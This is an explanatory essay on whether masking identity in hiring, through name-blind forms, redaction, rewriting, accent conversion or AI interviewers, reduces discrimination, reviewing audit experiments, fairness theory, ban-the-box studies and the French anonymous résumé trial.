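# Does masking identity through AI mediators reduce discrimination?

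## What it means to mask identity in a judgment

Masking means removing, replacing or altering information that reveals a person's group before someone judges that person. Employers strip names from job applications, orchestras hold auditions behind screens, journals withhold authors' names from reviewers, and some prosecutors read case files with signs of the suspect's race blacked out. The aim is to keep the decision-maker from acting on a protected characteristic, an attribute such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The simplest case for masking rests on fairness through unawareness, the idea that a decision is fair if the protected characteristic is not among its inputs.

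An AI mediator is an AI system that passes information between the person being judged and the judge. It may redact, rewrite or summarize that information, change the person's voice, or conduct an interview. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined the wider field as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. They sorted such systems by how much the AI changes, the medium, the goal, how much autonomy the AI has, and which side it acts for. A masking system is hard to classify by side because it hides the applicant's details for the applicant's benefit, but the employer chooses it and decides when to switch it off.

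### One application, from form to offer

An invented applicant, Farida Khan, aged 54, applies for an administrative post in the UK Civil Service. Her form includes her name, address and nationality, her jobs since 1993, answers about her skills, and a line about volunteering at a mosque. *Name-blind recruitment* (Manzoni, 2015) lists eleven details that the Civil Service conceals during the sift, the first reading of applications: age, title, first name, last name, preferred first name, employee number, email address, home address, telephone numbers, nationality and immigration details.

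| Step | What the judge sees without masking | What the judge sees with a name-blind sift |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Sift | The whole form | Job history with its dates, skills answers, the mosque |
| Invitation | The whole form | The whole form |
| Interview | The form, her face, voice and accent | The same |
| Offer | All of this and the panel's scores | The same |

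The recruiters' guidance, *Sifting job applications and issuing results (vX)*, describes software that lets a recruiter export forms without names only while the applications are in a "name blind state". A hiring service for schools, described in *Providing the ability to anonymise applications to support blind recruitment practices*, reveals personal details after shortlisting because staff need them for checks before the interview.

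None of this requires AI. An AI mediator matters because it can mask identity in the cells that a name-blind sift does not cover. It could remove the mention of the mosque from the text, change how Khan sounds, or interview her in place of the panel.

### Five forms of masking

Deleting fields from an application is the oldest and cheapest way to mask identity. It removes what the applicant entered in those fields but leaves everything they wrote elsewhere. In a comment on Manzoni's post, a reader named David objected that hiding his age would not help him because his employment history went back to 1974. The method is still common. Gould (2025), in *Government Departments*, told the UK Parliament that the Civil Service already widely uses anonymous CVs and name-blind recruitment.

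Redacting free text requires finding signs of identity within sentences rather than in labeled fields. Harvard Kennedy School's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* describes an algorithm that does this to case narratives before prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Redaction removes the names and descriptions that the software detects, but it leaves the writer's style and any facts that hint at a group without naming it.

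Rewriting or summarizing goes further, because the judge never reads the person's own words. A rewrite can remove dialect, spelling habits and gendered grammar. It keeps the facts unless someone instructs the system to drop them, but it can lose or invent evidence of merit. Deletion may not be enough in German, for example, because the ordinary word for a female teacher differs from the word for a male one. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) therefore anonymized German résumés, made the language gender-neutral, and then trained classifiers to recover gender and ethnicity from what remained. This tests for leakage, the degree to which someone can still infer a protected characteristic from masked material. A common measure of leakage is AUC, which scores how well a predictor separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

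A rewrite can also be as small as replacing dates with a duration. UK government guidance, *Reduce unconscious bias in CV screening* (2026), recommends that applicants list "4 years" of experience instead of "2016 to 2020", which hides career breaks and makes age harder to infer. According to the guidance, this gives applicants a 15% higher chance of an interview or job offer.

Software can mask identity in a live conversation by changing a speaker's voice, accent or face. Most voice software keeps what a speaker says but replaces the voice. Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PHONOS* that this alters timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognizable, but can leave the accent in place. Their system moves Indian-accented English toward General American with a delay of about a quarter of a second, and it can keep the speaker's timbre. In recordings of four speakers, an accent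 classifier labeled 13.5% of the original utterances as native and 97% of the converted ones. Human listeners' ratings of foreign accent also fell, from 5.0 to 4.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.9 for American speakers. Conversion made the speech less clear, as the error rate of an automatic transcriber rose from 11% to 24%. It does not change vocabulary, grammar or the content of the answers.

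Call centers already use AI tools that mask accents. Sanas, which makes one of these tools, says its goal is to reduce "accent-based discrimination", TechSpot reported. Canadian unions say a similar system at Telus Digital deceives customers, according to the OECD's *AI Accent Masking in Canadian Call Centres Sparks Transparency and Labor Concerns* (2026). Hancock and colleagues expected video filters to let people change their facial appearance during live calls.

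The last form replaces the human interviewer with an AI. This removes the interviewer's live reaction to a face or an accent, along with the small talk and follow-up questions that only some applicants get. Which identity cues remain depends on what the employer passes on to the person evaluating the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to human recruiters or AI voice agents, but human recruiters evaluated every interview afterwards and made the hiring decisions. Recruiters can still hear an accent in a recording, and a transcript that hides the accent may still include the applicant's name.

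### What masking is meant to stop

Economists divide discrimination by motive. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse out of dislike, however well its members are expected to perform. For example, an employer who does not want a Black colleague turns down a Black applicant even though he expects her to do the job well. Statistical discrimination means using group membership to guess at an individual quality that the person judging cannot observe. For example, a landlord who cannot tell whether a tenant will pay the rent guesses from the tenant's class background.

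Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, pooled 2,928 results from experiments in hiring and renting. The racial gap in positive replies was about 15% larger in hiring, while discrimination by social origin was about 43% greater in renting. They suggest that taste matters more for employers, who must work beside the people they pick, and statistical guessing more for landlords, who bear the risk of unpaid rent. This is plausible, but the experiments measured only replies, not motives. The motive matters for masking because someone who used a name to guess at something else, such as whether a tenant will pay, still wants to know it when the name is hidden and may guess from the details that remain.

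US law instead distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means making a decision because of a protected characteristic, such as when a recruiter discards a résumé because the applicant is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. For example, software might mark down every employment gap when women have more gaps and the employer cannot show that the rule serves the job. A usual first check for disparate impact is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If an employer picks 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, and US practice commonly treats anything under 0.8 as a warning sign. Masking is meant to prevent disparate treatment, so hiding Khan's name does not change a rule that penalizes career breaks.

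### How a name swap measures discrimination

Much of the evidence that identity sways employers comes from name-swapping experiments, also called correspondence experiments or résumé audits. Researchers send fictitious applications with randomly assigned names to real vacancies and count callbacks, which are interview invitations or other positive replies. Because the names are random, the résumés in each group are otherwise alike on average, so a gap too large for chance must come from the names. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes the classic 2004 experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African American names.

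Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 US advertisements for new graduates in 2016 and 2017. Each advertisement received four résumés, sent on different days and listing different universities, so that employers would not notice the test. The names included Colin Schneider for a white man, Darius Jackson for a Black man and Gabriela Lopez for a Hispanic woman. In management jobs, callbacks for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28% lower than for white men. A Black man had to send roughly seven applications for management jobs to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five. The callback gap between Black and white men was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 in office and administrative support.

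Braun and colleagues argue that gaps widen where the reader must judge "fit" and narrow where the reader has criteria to check. They also assigned credentials at random. Two of these, a client-facing internship and a combination of programming and data skills, narrowed the gap by about four points in jobs with checkable criteria but did not narrow it in jobs that rest on judgment. The type of job was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the two kinds of job could partly explain this result.

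Employers also differ in how much they discriminate. In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The gap varied substantially between companies, and masking can do little to reduce it at companies where it is already small.

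Name-swap experiments show that there is discrimination to remove, but not whether masking would remove it, because their fictitious résumés differ only in the name. Real résumés also differ in schools, languages and addresses, which can also suggest identity and remain visible when the name is hidden. The experiments also measure only callbacks, which come before any interview or offer.

### Where a disparity can go

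Relocation occurs when masking removes a disparity at one point and the disparity reappears at a later stage, through another cue, or in another actor's decisions.

Other cues work as proxies, meaning they help to predict a protected characteristic without stating it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 neutral résumés without names and added only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with ethnic groups and genders in Singapore. The large language models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these additions and tended to favor résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Because they chose the markers from common stereotypes, the result shows that these effects can occur, but not how often they occur with ordinary résumés.

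Discrimination can most obviously return at later stages, since identity is usually revealed before the final decision. The city council in Gothenburg, Sweden, tried fully anonymous applications. According to Imperial College London's *Guide for Hiring Managers on Anonymous Recruitment*, women and ethnic minority candidates became more likely to reach an interview, but only women became more likely to get the job.

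The mediator can also introduce disparities of its own. Some are familiar biases. On one real recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Other disparities have no equivalent in human evaluation. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven AI models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. In the worst pairing, the choice of writing tool alone pushed about two of 25 well-qualified candidates behind weaker ones. The letters that fared worst came from small models that applicants can run free on a laptop. This would disadvantage any group whose members are less likely to pay for a better tool, although it is not discrimination by race or sex.

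A mediator can also change how much weight a person's words carry. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI voiced the views of junior members to protect them. One senior member said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

It can also change which applicants stay in the hiring process. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Recorded interviews with no interviewer present cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to finish one. Yet the AI that scored the recordings shortlisted over 10 percentage points more women than human evaluators did. An audit of the scores alone would have found that the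 tool helps women, but it would not have counted the women who dropped out before being scored.

### Three questions for every study

Studies of masking measure very different things under the same name, and three questions sort them.

1. Was identity really hidden? The direct test is to give the masked material to people or to a classifier and see how well they guess. Without it, a finding of "no effect" could mean that judges do not discriminate or that the mask leaked.
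2. Did the decision change? What counts is the gap between groups, with and without the mask, and preferably with chance deciding which cases get it. Suppose callbacks run at 20% for men and 14% for women, and masking brings them to 15% and 14%. The gap has shrunk from six points to one, and no additional woman has had a call.
3. Did the final outcome change? A callback is worth little without the offer, and the two can move apart. The outcome also has to be split by group: Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, a figure that on its own leaves open whether any gap between groups narrowed.

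## What theory predicts when a characteristic is hidden

Fairness through unawareness has a one-line mathematical form. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, divide what a decision-maker sees about a person, x, into protected features xₚ, such as race or gender, and unprotected features xᵤ, such as credit history. A decision rule d satisfies unawareness, which they call anti-classification, if

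d(x) = d(x′) whenever xᵤ = x′ᵤ.

Two people who match on every unprotected feature must get the same decision. If Farida Khan sent her form twice, once under her own name and once as Sarah Miller, the sift would have to treat both forms alike, and deleting the name guarantees that it does.

The rule compares only people who match on everything else, so it does not limit how the decision-maker uses the unprotected features. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of literacy tests, which did not mention race but which US officials used until the 1960s to keep Black citizens from voting. Banks did something similar with redlining, refusing loans to whole neighborhoods because most residents were poor or not white.

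Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe redlining as a case of redundant encoding, in which other data carry the same information as the protected characteristic. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted men's orientation from their male friends' orientation. Redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody intends it or knows it is there.

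### How weak cues add up

Most cues on a job application reveal much less than a list of friends, but a reader or a model can combine them. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to a group, so the odds of an applicant belonging to it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose five cues, such as a language, a sport, a district, a school and a volunteer post, are each twice as common inside the group as outside. Each cue that appears on the form doubles the odds.

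| Cues seen | Odds of membership | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.25 × 32 = 8 | 89% |

This multiplication requires the cues to be independent within each group. If the five always occur together, they count as a single cue and the probability reaches only 33%. Few applicants will show all five, and a missing cue lowers the odds. If each cue appears on 60% of the group's forms and 30% of other forms, only 8% of group members show the full set. Even so, a predictor that counts cues would reach an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for a single cue.

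*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes the same point about web browsing. A visit to Pinterest was slightly more common among American women than men, so one visit is weak evidence of a visitor's sex, but a full browsing history contains many such differences. The chapter also explains why training leads a model to use them. Suppose an employer trains a model on past decisions in which managers marked women down, then deletes the column for sex and retrains it. The model is trained only to reproduce those decisions, so it gives weight to whatever else separates the women from the men. With enough features, the new model can be essentially equivalent to the old one. A human recruiter reading quickly has no such procedure for recovering what the form leaves out, although one who wants to know may look for it.

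Removing every proxy for the hidden characteristic as well could leave the decision-maker with little to go on. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that nearly every commonly used feature correlates with group membership to some degree, and that some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) shows that hiding a proxy removes its influence on a prediction if the proxy has no causal effect on any of the remaining features. It treats names, appearance and languages spoken at home as proxies, and its test for influence is whether changing the proxy would change the prediction. A name does not change the content of a degree course, for example. But if earlier employers rejected Khan because of her name, her job history is shorter as a result, and this will still count against her in a sift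 that hides the name. The condition also covers only the influence of the name itself, and her religion or ethnicity may have affected her record in other ways.

### How masking removes context

Hiding group identity completely can still hurt the group it is meant to protect, because the same fact may predict ability differently in different groups. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 800 belong to a majority and 200 to a minority, and half of each group can do the job. In the majority, 10% of those who can do the job and 40% of those who can't have a career gap. In the minority, 40% and 50% do, perhaps because able minority workers have more trouble finding jobs. A career gap is therefore a much stronger sign that a candidate can't do the job in the majority than in the minority.

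| | Majority | Minority | Identity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates with a gap | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Able candidates among them | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Chance that a candidate with a gap is able | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Chance that a candidate without a gap is able | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Suppose the employer interviews any candidate with at least a 0.4 chance of being able. When she can see identity, she interviews every minority candidate and the 75% of majority candidates who have no gap. When identity is hidden, she gives every candidate with a gap a 0.28 chance of being able and rejects them all. The majority's interview rate stays at 75%, and the minority's falls from 100% to 55%. Forty of the 90 minority candidates who lose an interview are able. French economists later tested anonymous résumés and found a pattern that fits this model.

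This result depends on where the employer sets the threshold.

| Minimum chance of being able | Identity visible: majority / minority interviewed | Identity hidden: majority / minority interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.40 | 75% / 100% | 75% / 55% |
| 0.50 | 75% / 55% | 75% / 55% |
| 0.57 | 75% / 0% | 75% / 55% |

At a threshold of 0.57, the mask helps the minority a great deal. Minority candidates without a gap are slightly less likely to be able than majority candidates without one, and an employer who can see identity rejects all of them because of that small difference. This employer has no prejudice and knows the correct figures. An employer who dislikes the minority and demands a 0.6 chance of ability only from its members would also interview none of them, until a mask forced her to apply the same standard to everyone.

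Dwork and colleagues propose a different remedy: stating openly how similar any two people are for the task at hand, then requiring similar treatment for similar people. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, and let M(x) be the probabilities of each outcome for person x. They require that D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. The distance measure could count a career gap as a smaller difference for a minority candidate than for a majority candidate. However, someone has to supply that measure, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect comparisons between members of different groups to need human insight as well as data.

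### When a model should know the characteristic

Predictive models also lose context when a characteristic is hidden. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores how likely defendants are to reoffend without taking gender into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted the scores against actual reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore detain some women who posed less risk than some men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

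In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a general argument against blinding algorithms to race. They argue that a preference for fairness should not change how an organization estimates who will do well, but may change how it uses those estimates, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. In data on college admissions, they found that including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

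In the invented candidate pool, the employer interviews more able people and more minority candidates when she can see identity. Suppose she has 800 interview slots. If she can see identity, she interviews everyone without a gap and then the 90 minority candidates with gaps. This group includes 460 able people and all 200 minority candidates. If identity is hidden, she has to fill the last 90 slots at random from all 290 candidates with gaps, and on average she interviews about 445 able people and 138 minority candidates.

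This argument has a legal problem and a statistical one. Setting a lower threshold for one race is disparate treatment on its face, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. Statistically, a model can learn only from recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Hiring data can have the same flaw. If managers have rated minority staff too harshly, a model that knows each worker's group will reproduce that bias when it predicts performance.

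In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose, as a compromise, estimating the model with the characteristic included and then averaging it out. Suppose an employer predicts performance ratings from where people live. Living in a certain district lowers the rating by 2 points, and belonging to a minority group lowers it by 10. The minority makes up 80% of the district's residents and 10% of people elsewhere.

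1. A blind model cannot see group membership, so it assigns most of the group's penalty to the district. Residents lose 2 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 9 points, including those from the majority.
2. A model that includes group membership separates the two effects and estimates them correctly at 2 and 10.
3. To make predictions, the employer gives every applicant the same value for group membership, the average for the whole population. The 10-point penalty becomes a constant that cannot affect anyone's rank, and residents lose only 2 points.

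Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model that excludes the contested variables altogether. As one legal remedy for proxy discrimination by AI, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) similarly propose requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables. An employer needs data on a characteristic to average it out, and Prince and Schwarcz also suggest making firms collect and disclose data on protected characteristics.

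Averaging suits cases where the group difference in the data is itself unfair, as with the harsh ratings, but it does not restore lost context. If the employer averages the two groups' figures for a career gap, weighted 80 to 20, every candidate with a gap has a chance of 0.25. Able minority candidates got 0.28 from a simple mask, so averaging does not help them. Averaging out gender would likewise give men and women with the same record the same risk score, the error that Wisconsin's separate tools are meant to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues would keep the characteristic in the final prediction, while Pope and Sydnor would remove its direct effect. The better choice depends largely on whether the recorded difference between groups is real.

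A person reading an application cannot use either method, because they cannot estimate an effect and then set it to the average. An AI system that scores applicants could use either one if someone gives it the characteristic.

### Testing the theory with hidden criminal records

If judges discriminate statistically, hiding a fact should lead them to guess at it. The best-known tests of this come from US "ban the box" rules, which remove the criminal conviction tick box from job applications and stop employers from asking about convictions until late in the hiring process. This is roughly the reverse of masking identity, because it hides a fact about the person and leaves signs of the group visible. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) cites an estimate that 32% of Black men born in 2001 will spend time in prison, compared with 17% of Hispanic men and 6%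 of white men. An employer who wants to avoid people with records, and can no longer ask, might therefore avoid young Black men.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box rules took effect. They randomly assigned each applicant a criminal history and a race, signaled by name. Before the change, employers called back white applicants slightly more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. Afterwards the gap was more than four times as large, according to the University of Michigan's summary, or six times as large, according to Doleac and Hansen. White applicants with records gained the most. The new callback rate for Black applicants fell between the earlier rates for Black men with and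 without records, so the rules helped those with records and hurt those without. Agan and Starr concluded that the policy alone is counterproductive for reducing racial disparity in employment. They suggested pairing it with stronger enforcement of discrimination law or with tax credits for hiring people with records.

Doleac and Hansen measured employment, which studies using fictitious applicants cannot do. They compared places that adopted a rule with places that had not, before and after, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. Their main sample was about 503,000 men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a rule took effect, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed, a fall of 5.1%. Hispanic men were 2.3 points less likely to be employed, though that estimate is less certain,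 and white men's employment showed no clear change.

Several details fit the idea that employers were guessing. The fall was larger when high unemployment made it easier for employers to turn whole groups away, and smaller where Black people made up more of the local population. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job. Because of their gains, a loss for young Black men need not mean a loss for Black men overall.

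Doleac and Hansen also review studies of other facts about applicants. Hiding a fact hurts a group most when employers assume something worse than the truth. When employers began requiring drug tests, Black employment rose by 7 to 30%, apparently because Black applicants who did not use drugs could now prove it. When governments banned credit checks, Black job-seekers became 7 to 16% less likely to find work. But a national company that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants score lower on average, saw no change in the racial makeup of its staff.

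Later work has weakened the employment finding. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in Doleac and Hansen's record of which places had adopted rules and when. After the corrections, the results from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same, but the American Community Survey showed no detectable effect. The difference between the two surveys was too large to be explained by chance. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found no systematic link between the rules and the employment of less educated men of any age or racial group. They suspect that the rules are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records, either of which would give employers little reason to guess which applicants have one.

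In a study first circulated in 2016 and published in 2021, Shoag and Veuger found that employment rose in high-crime neighborhoods relative to low-crime ones after the rules took effect. Doleac and Hansen object that the 2016 version did not account for changes in who lived there. Employment can also rise in a neighborhood overall while falling among its young Black men, so both findings could be true.

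The National Employment Law Project (NELP), an advocacy group, raised a different objection, that critics were blaming the reform for discrimination by employers. An employer who assumes that a Black applicant has a criminal record is discriminating by race, which the law already forbids. This is a fair point about who is at fault, but it does not change the prediction about what employers will do.

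The callback experiment is good evidence that employers in two places guessed from race whether applicants had a criminal record when they couldn't see the record itself. It is unsettled whether many people across the country missed out on jobs as a result. The experiment also suggests that it matters which items an organization hides together. Agan and Starr signaled race through names, so hiding names as well as records would have left those employers with no basis for the guess, though real applications contain other cues.

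### When masking should help, do nothing or harm

Masking should help when judges would otherwise count the characteristic against people, whether because they dislike the group, hold a mistaken belief about it, or respond to a small average difference between groups that falls at the decision threshold. The remaining material must also reveal little about which group a person belongs to, and must mean about the same thing for everyone. A short list of test scores comes closer to this than a career history. The gain is more likely to last if people who learn the person's identity later in the process do not share the first judge's bias.

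Masking a characteristic should have no effect if the judge was not using it, as at the large US companies where Kline and colleagues found little or no racial gap in callbacks. It should also have no effect if other cues reveal the group and the judge acts on them, or if the disparity comes from a rule that applies to everyone, such as a penalty for career gaps. Masking can also have no effect when a model is retrained on biased decisions, because the model infers the missing characteristic from the rest of the data.

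Masking is likely to harm a group when evaluators were using identity in its favor, either to increase its numbers or to make allowance for circumstances, such as a career gap, that are weak evidence of ability. Harm is also likely when masking hides facts that would have cleared the group's members of suspicion, such as a clean criminal record, but leaves their group membership visible. If some recruiters in an organization mark minority applicants down and others in the same organization make allowances for them, masking will stop both, and the average effect may be close to zero even though many individual decisions changed.

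## Randomized trials of anonymous job applications

A randomized trial of masking removes signs of identity from a randomly chosen set of applications and leaves the rest unchanged. It can therefore test whether masking changes recruiters' decisions, which name-swap experiments don't settle. Few employers have run such a trial, and the result of the best-known one was the opposite of what people expected.

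### Anonymous résumés at the French employment service

In 2006 France passed a law requiring companies with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the decree needed to bring it into force. Instead, in 2009 it set up a trial in eight départements through Pôle Emploi, the public employment service. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) published the results in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. Their earlier official report, *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (2011), describes how the trial worked.

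1. A company with more than 50 employees advertised a job lasting over three months and asked Pôle Emploi to preselect candidates. The adviser invited it to join the trial and explained that it had an even chance of receiving anonymous résumés. The company could refuse.
2. The adviser picked suitable candidates and recorded a first batch.
3. A computer drew lots for the vacancy. Either every résumé in the batch kept its personal details or every one lost them.
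4. The recruiter chose whom to interview. If the résumés were anonymous, the adviser made the appointments, so the recruiter learned who the candidates were only on meeting them.

The draw had to come after the adviser's selection, because an adviser who knew the résumés would be anonymous might have picked different people. Some advisers drew lots too early or with very few candidates, so the researchers dropped 15 vacancies from the first five months. The trial started slowly, at about five vacancies a week, partly because candidates had trouble with the online résumé form. From February 2010, advisers could send ordinary résumés to Pôle Emploi's head office, where staff drew the lots and removed the identifying details by hand. About four in five vacancies were handled this way.

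The anonymous résumés omitted the candidate's name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children, according to *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anonymes, en France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies. Of the companies invited, 62% agreed to take part, 1,005 in all. The results for candidates come from 1,268 applicants to 598 vacancies.

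### Minority candidates lost interviews

The researchers counted as minority candidates people born abroad or to immigrant parents, and people living in deprived neighborhoods, as J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains. The official report gives these chances of an interview:

| | Named résumé | Anonymous résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

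The gap in selection rates between the groups grew from 2.4 percentage points with named résumés to about 13 with anonymous ones. The ratio of the two rates fell from 0.8, the usual US threshold for flagging possible adverse impact, to about 0.27. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 percentage points.

A sample of this size leaves the estimates quite uncertain. If the minority and other candidates were equally numerous under both procedures, each of the four groups would have about 317 people, and sampling error alone would give the 10.7-point change a 95% margin of about seven points either way. We can therefore be fairly confident of the direction of the change but not of its size. The hiring result is even less certain because few applicants got a job. If about 3% of each group did, the margin would be nearly four points, about as large as the effect.

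Masking moved interviews from some candidates to others without changing the total number. Companies filled their vacancies as often and as quickly as before, and kept similar shares of new staff after the trial period. Masking covered only the candidates whom Pôle Emploi sent. Companies could still take named applications from elsewhere, and two in three hires in the sample came through other channels.

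### Why anonymity hurt them

Employers who received named résumés knew that researchers were watching, which might have led them to treat minority candidates unusually well. Behaghel and colleagues looked for this effect and rejected it as an explanation. In the published article, they instead attribute their results to the self-selection of companies and the loss of context.

Self-selection means that the companies that joined differed from those that refused. The 2011 report gave this limited weight, arguing that not all the volunteers had exemplary records on discrimination. By 2015, self-selection had become one of the two main explanations. J-PAL notes that volunteers and refusers were similar in several observable respects, but that volunteers were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates when applications included names as usual.

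Relying on volunteers limits which employers the result applies to, but it does not bias the comparison between named and anonymous résumés, because the volunteers were randomly assigned to one or the other. It also cannot fully explain the result, since masking identity hurts minority candidates only where employers' knowledge of it was helping them.

Minority candidates got slightly fewer interviews than others when recruiters could see their names. When résumés were anonymous and recruiters could judge only the rest of the page, minority candidates fell 13 points behind, so knowing who the candidates were had closed most of that gap.

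The other explanation is that anonymization removes useful context. A recruiter who knows that someone lives in a deprived neighborhood can make allowance for an interrupted work history, as in the invented pool of candidates with career gaps. J-PAL reports that the participating companies gave less weight to interruptions and other negative signals when the candidate belonged to a minority, as this explanation predicts.

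These recruiters may have overlooked gaps in minority candidates' résumés because they were judging ability more accurately, or simply because they wanted to hire more minority candidates. If seeing names had improved their judgment, the people hired from named résumés should have done better on the job, but similar shares passed the trial period whether or not their résumés had shown names. This is a weak test because there were so few hires, but it doesn't support the idea that the extra context improved the choice.

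*The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* describes a recent online experiment that isolates the effect of lost context more cleanly. In an artificial labor market, 4,674 UK participants were randomly sorted into groups of one employer and two candidates, a man and a woman. The candidates had 40 seconds to click on the ink colors of printed color names, a task at which men and women did equally well. Before the task, each candidate announced a target score. The employer saw both targets, with or without the candidates' first names, and chose whom to hire. For each correct answer, a hired candidate earned 30 points and a rejected one earned five.

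Women set lower targets than men of the same ability, and a higher target generally improved a candidate's chances. When employers could see candidates' names, they expected men to fall further short of their targets and allowed for it. Hiding the names removed this allowance, so women's lower targets counted fully against them. Women became 8% less likely to be hired and earned about 14% less. This held whether employers were paid according to the candidate's score or lost a bonus if the candidate missed the target.

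Roles and masking were both randomly assigned, so self-selection into masking cannot explain this result. The setting exaggerates how much context matters, because a real recruiter has more information than a single number reflecting a candidate's boastfulness or modesty. But covering letters and self-assessments also convey these traits, so hiding a candidate's sex while leaving them unchanged could have a similar effect.

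### Recruiters who prefer their own sex

In the French trial anonymous résumés made no difference to women's chances on average. That average conceals large changes in opposite directions, because recruiters tended to favor candidates of their own sex. The 2011 report gives the chances of candidates whose recruiter was a man:

| | Named résumé | Anonymous résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Women: interview | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
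| Men: interview | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |
| Women: job | 1 in 167 | 1 in 17 |
| Men: job | 1 in 34 | 1 in 59 |

The pattern reversed when the recruiter was a woman, though the effect was weaker. Young recruiters likewise favored young candidates for interviews, but not when the candidates' ages were hidden. Because Pôle Emploi dealt with recruiters of both sexes and various ages, the gains and losses from anonymity canceled out.

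Women with male recruiters still benefited from anonymous résumés after the interview revealed their sex. Of the women these men interviewed, about one in three got the job when résumés were anonymous, compared with about one in six when résumés were named. If the men had only postponed their discrimination until the interview, the share hired should have been lower with anonymous résumés.

These figures are too dramatic to take at face value, though. If men's and women's résumés were equally good, a mask that removed a preference for men should have made their chances of an interview equal. Instead, women became twice as likely as men to get an interview. The women in these pools may have had stronger résumés, or the numbers may have been small enough for chance to matter, since a rate of one in 167 in a sample of this size can depend on a single person.

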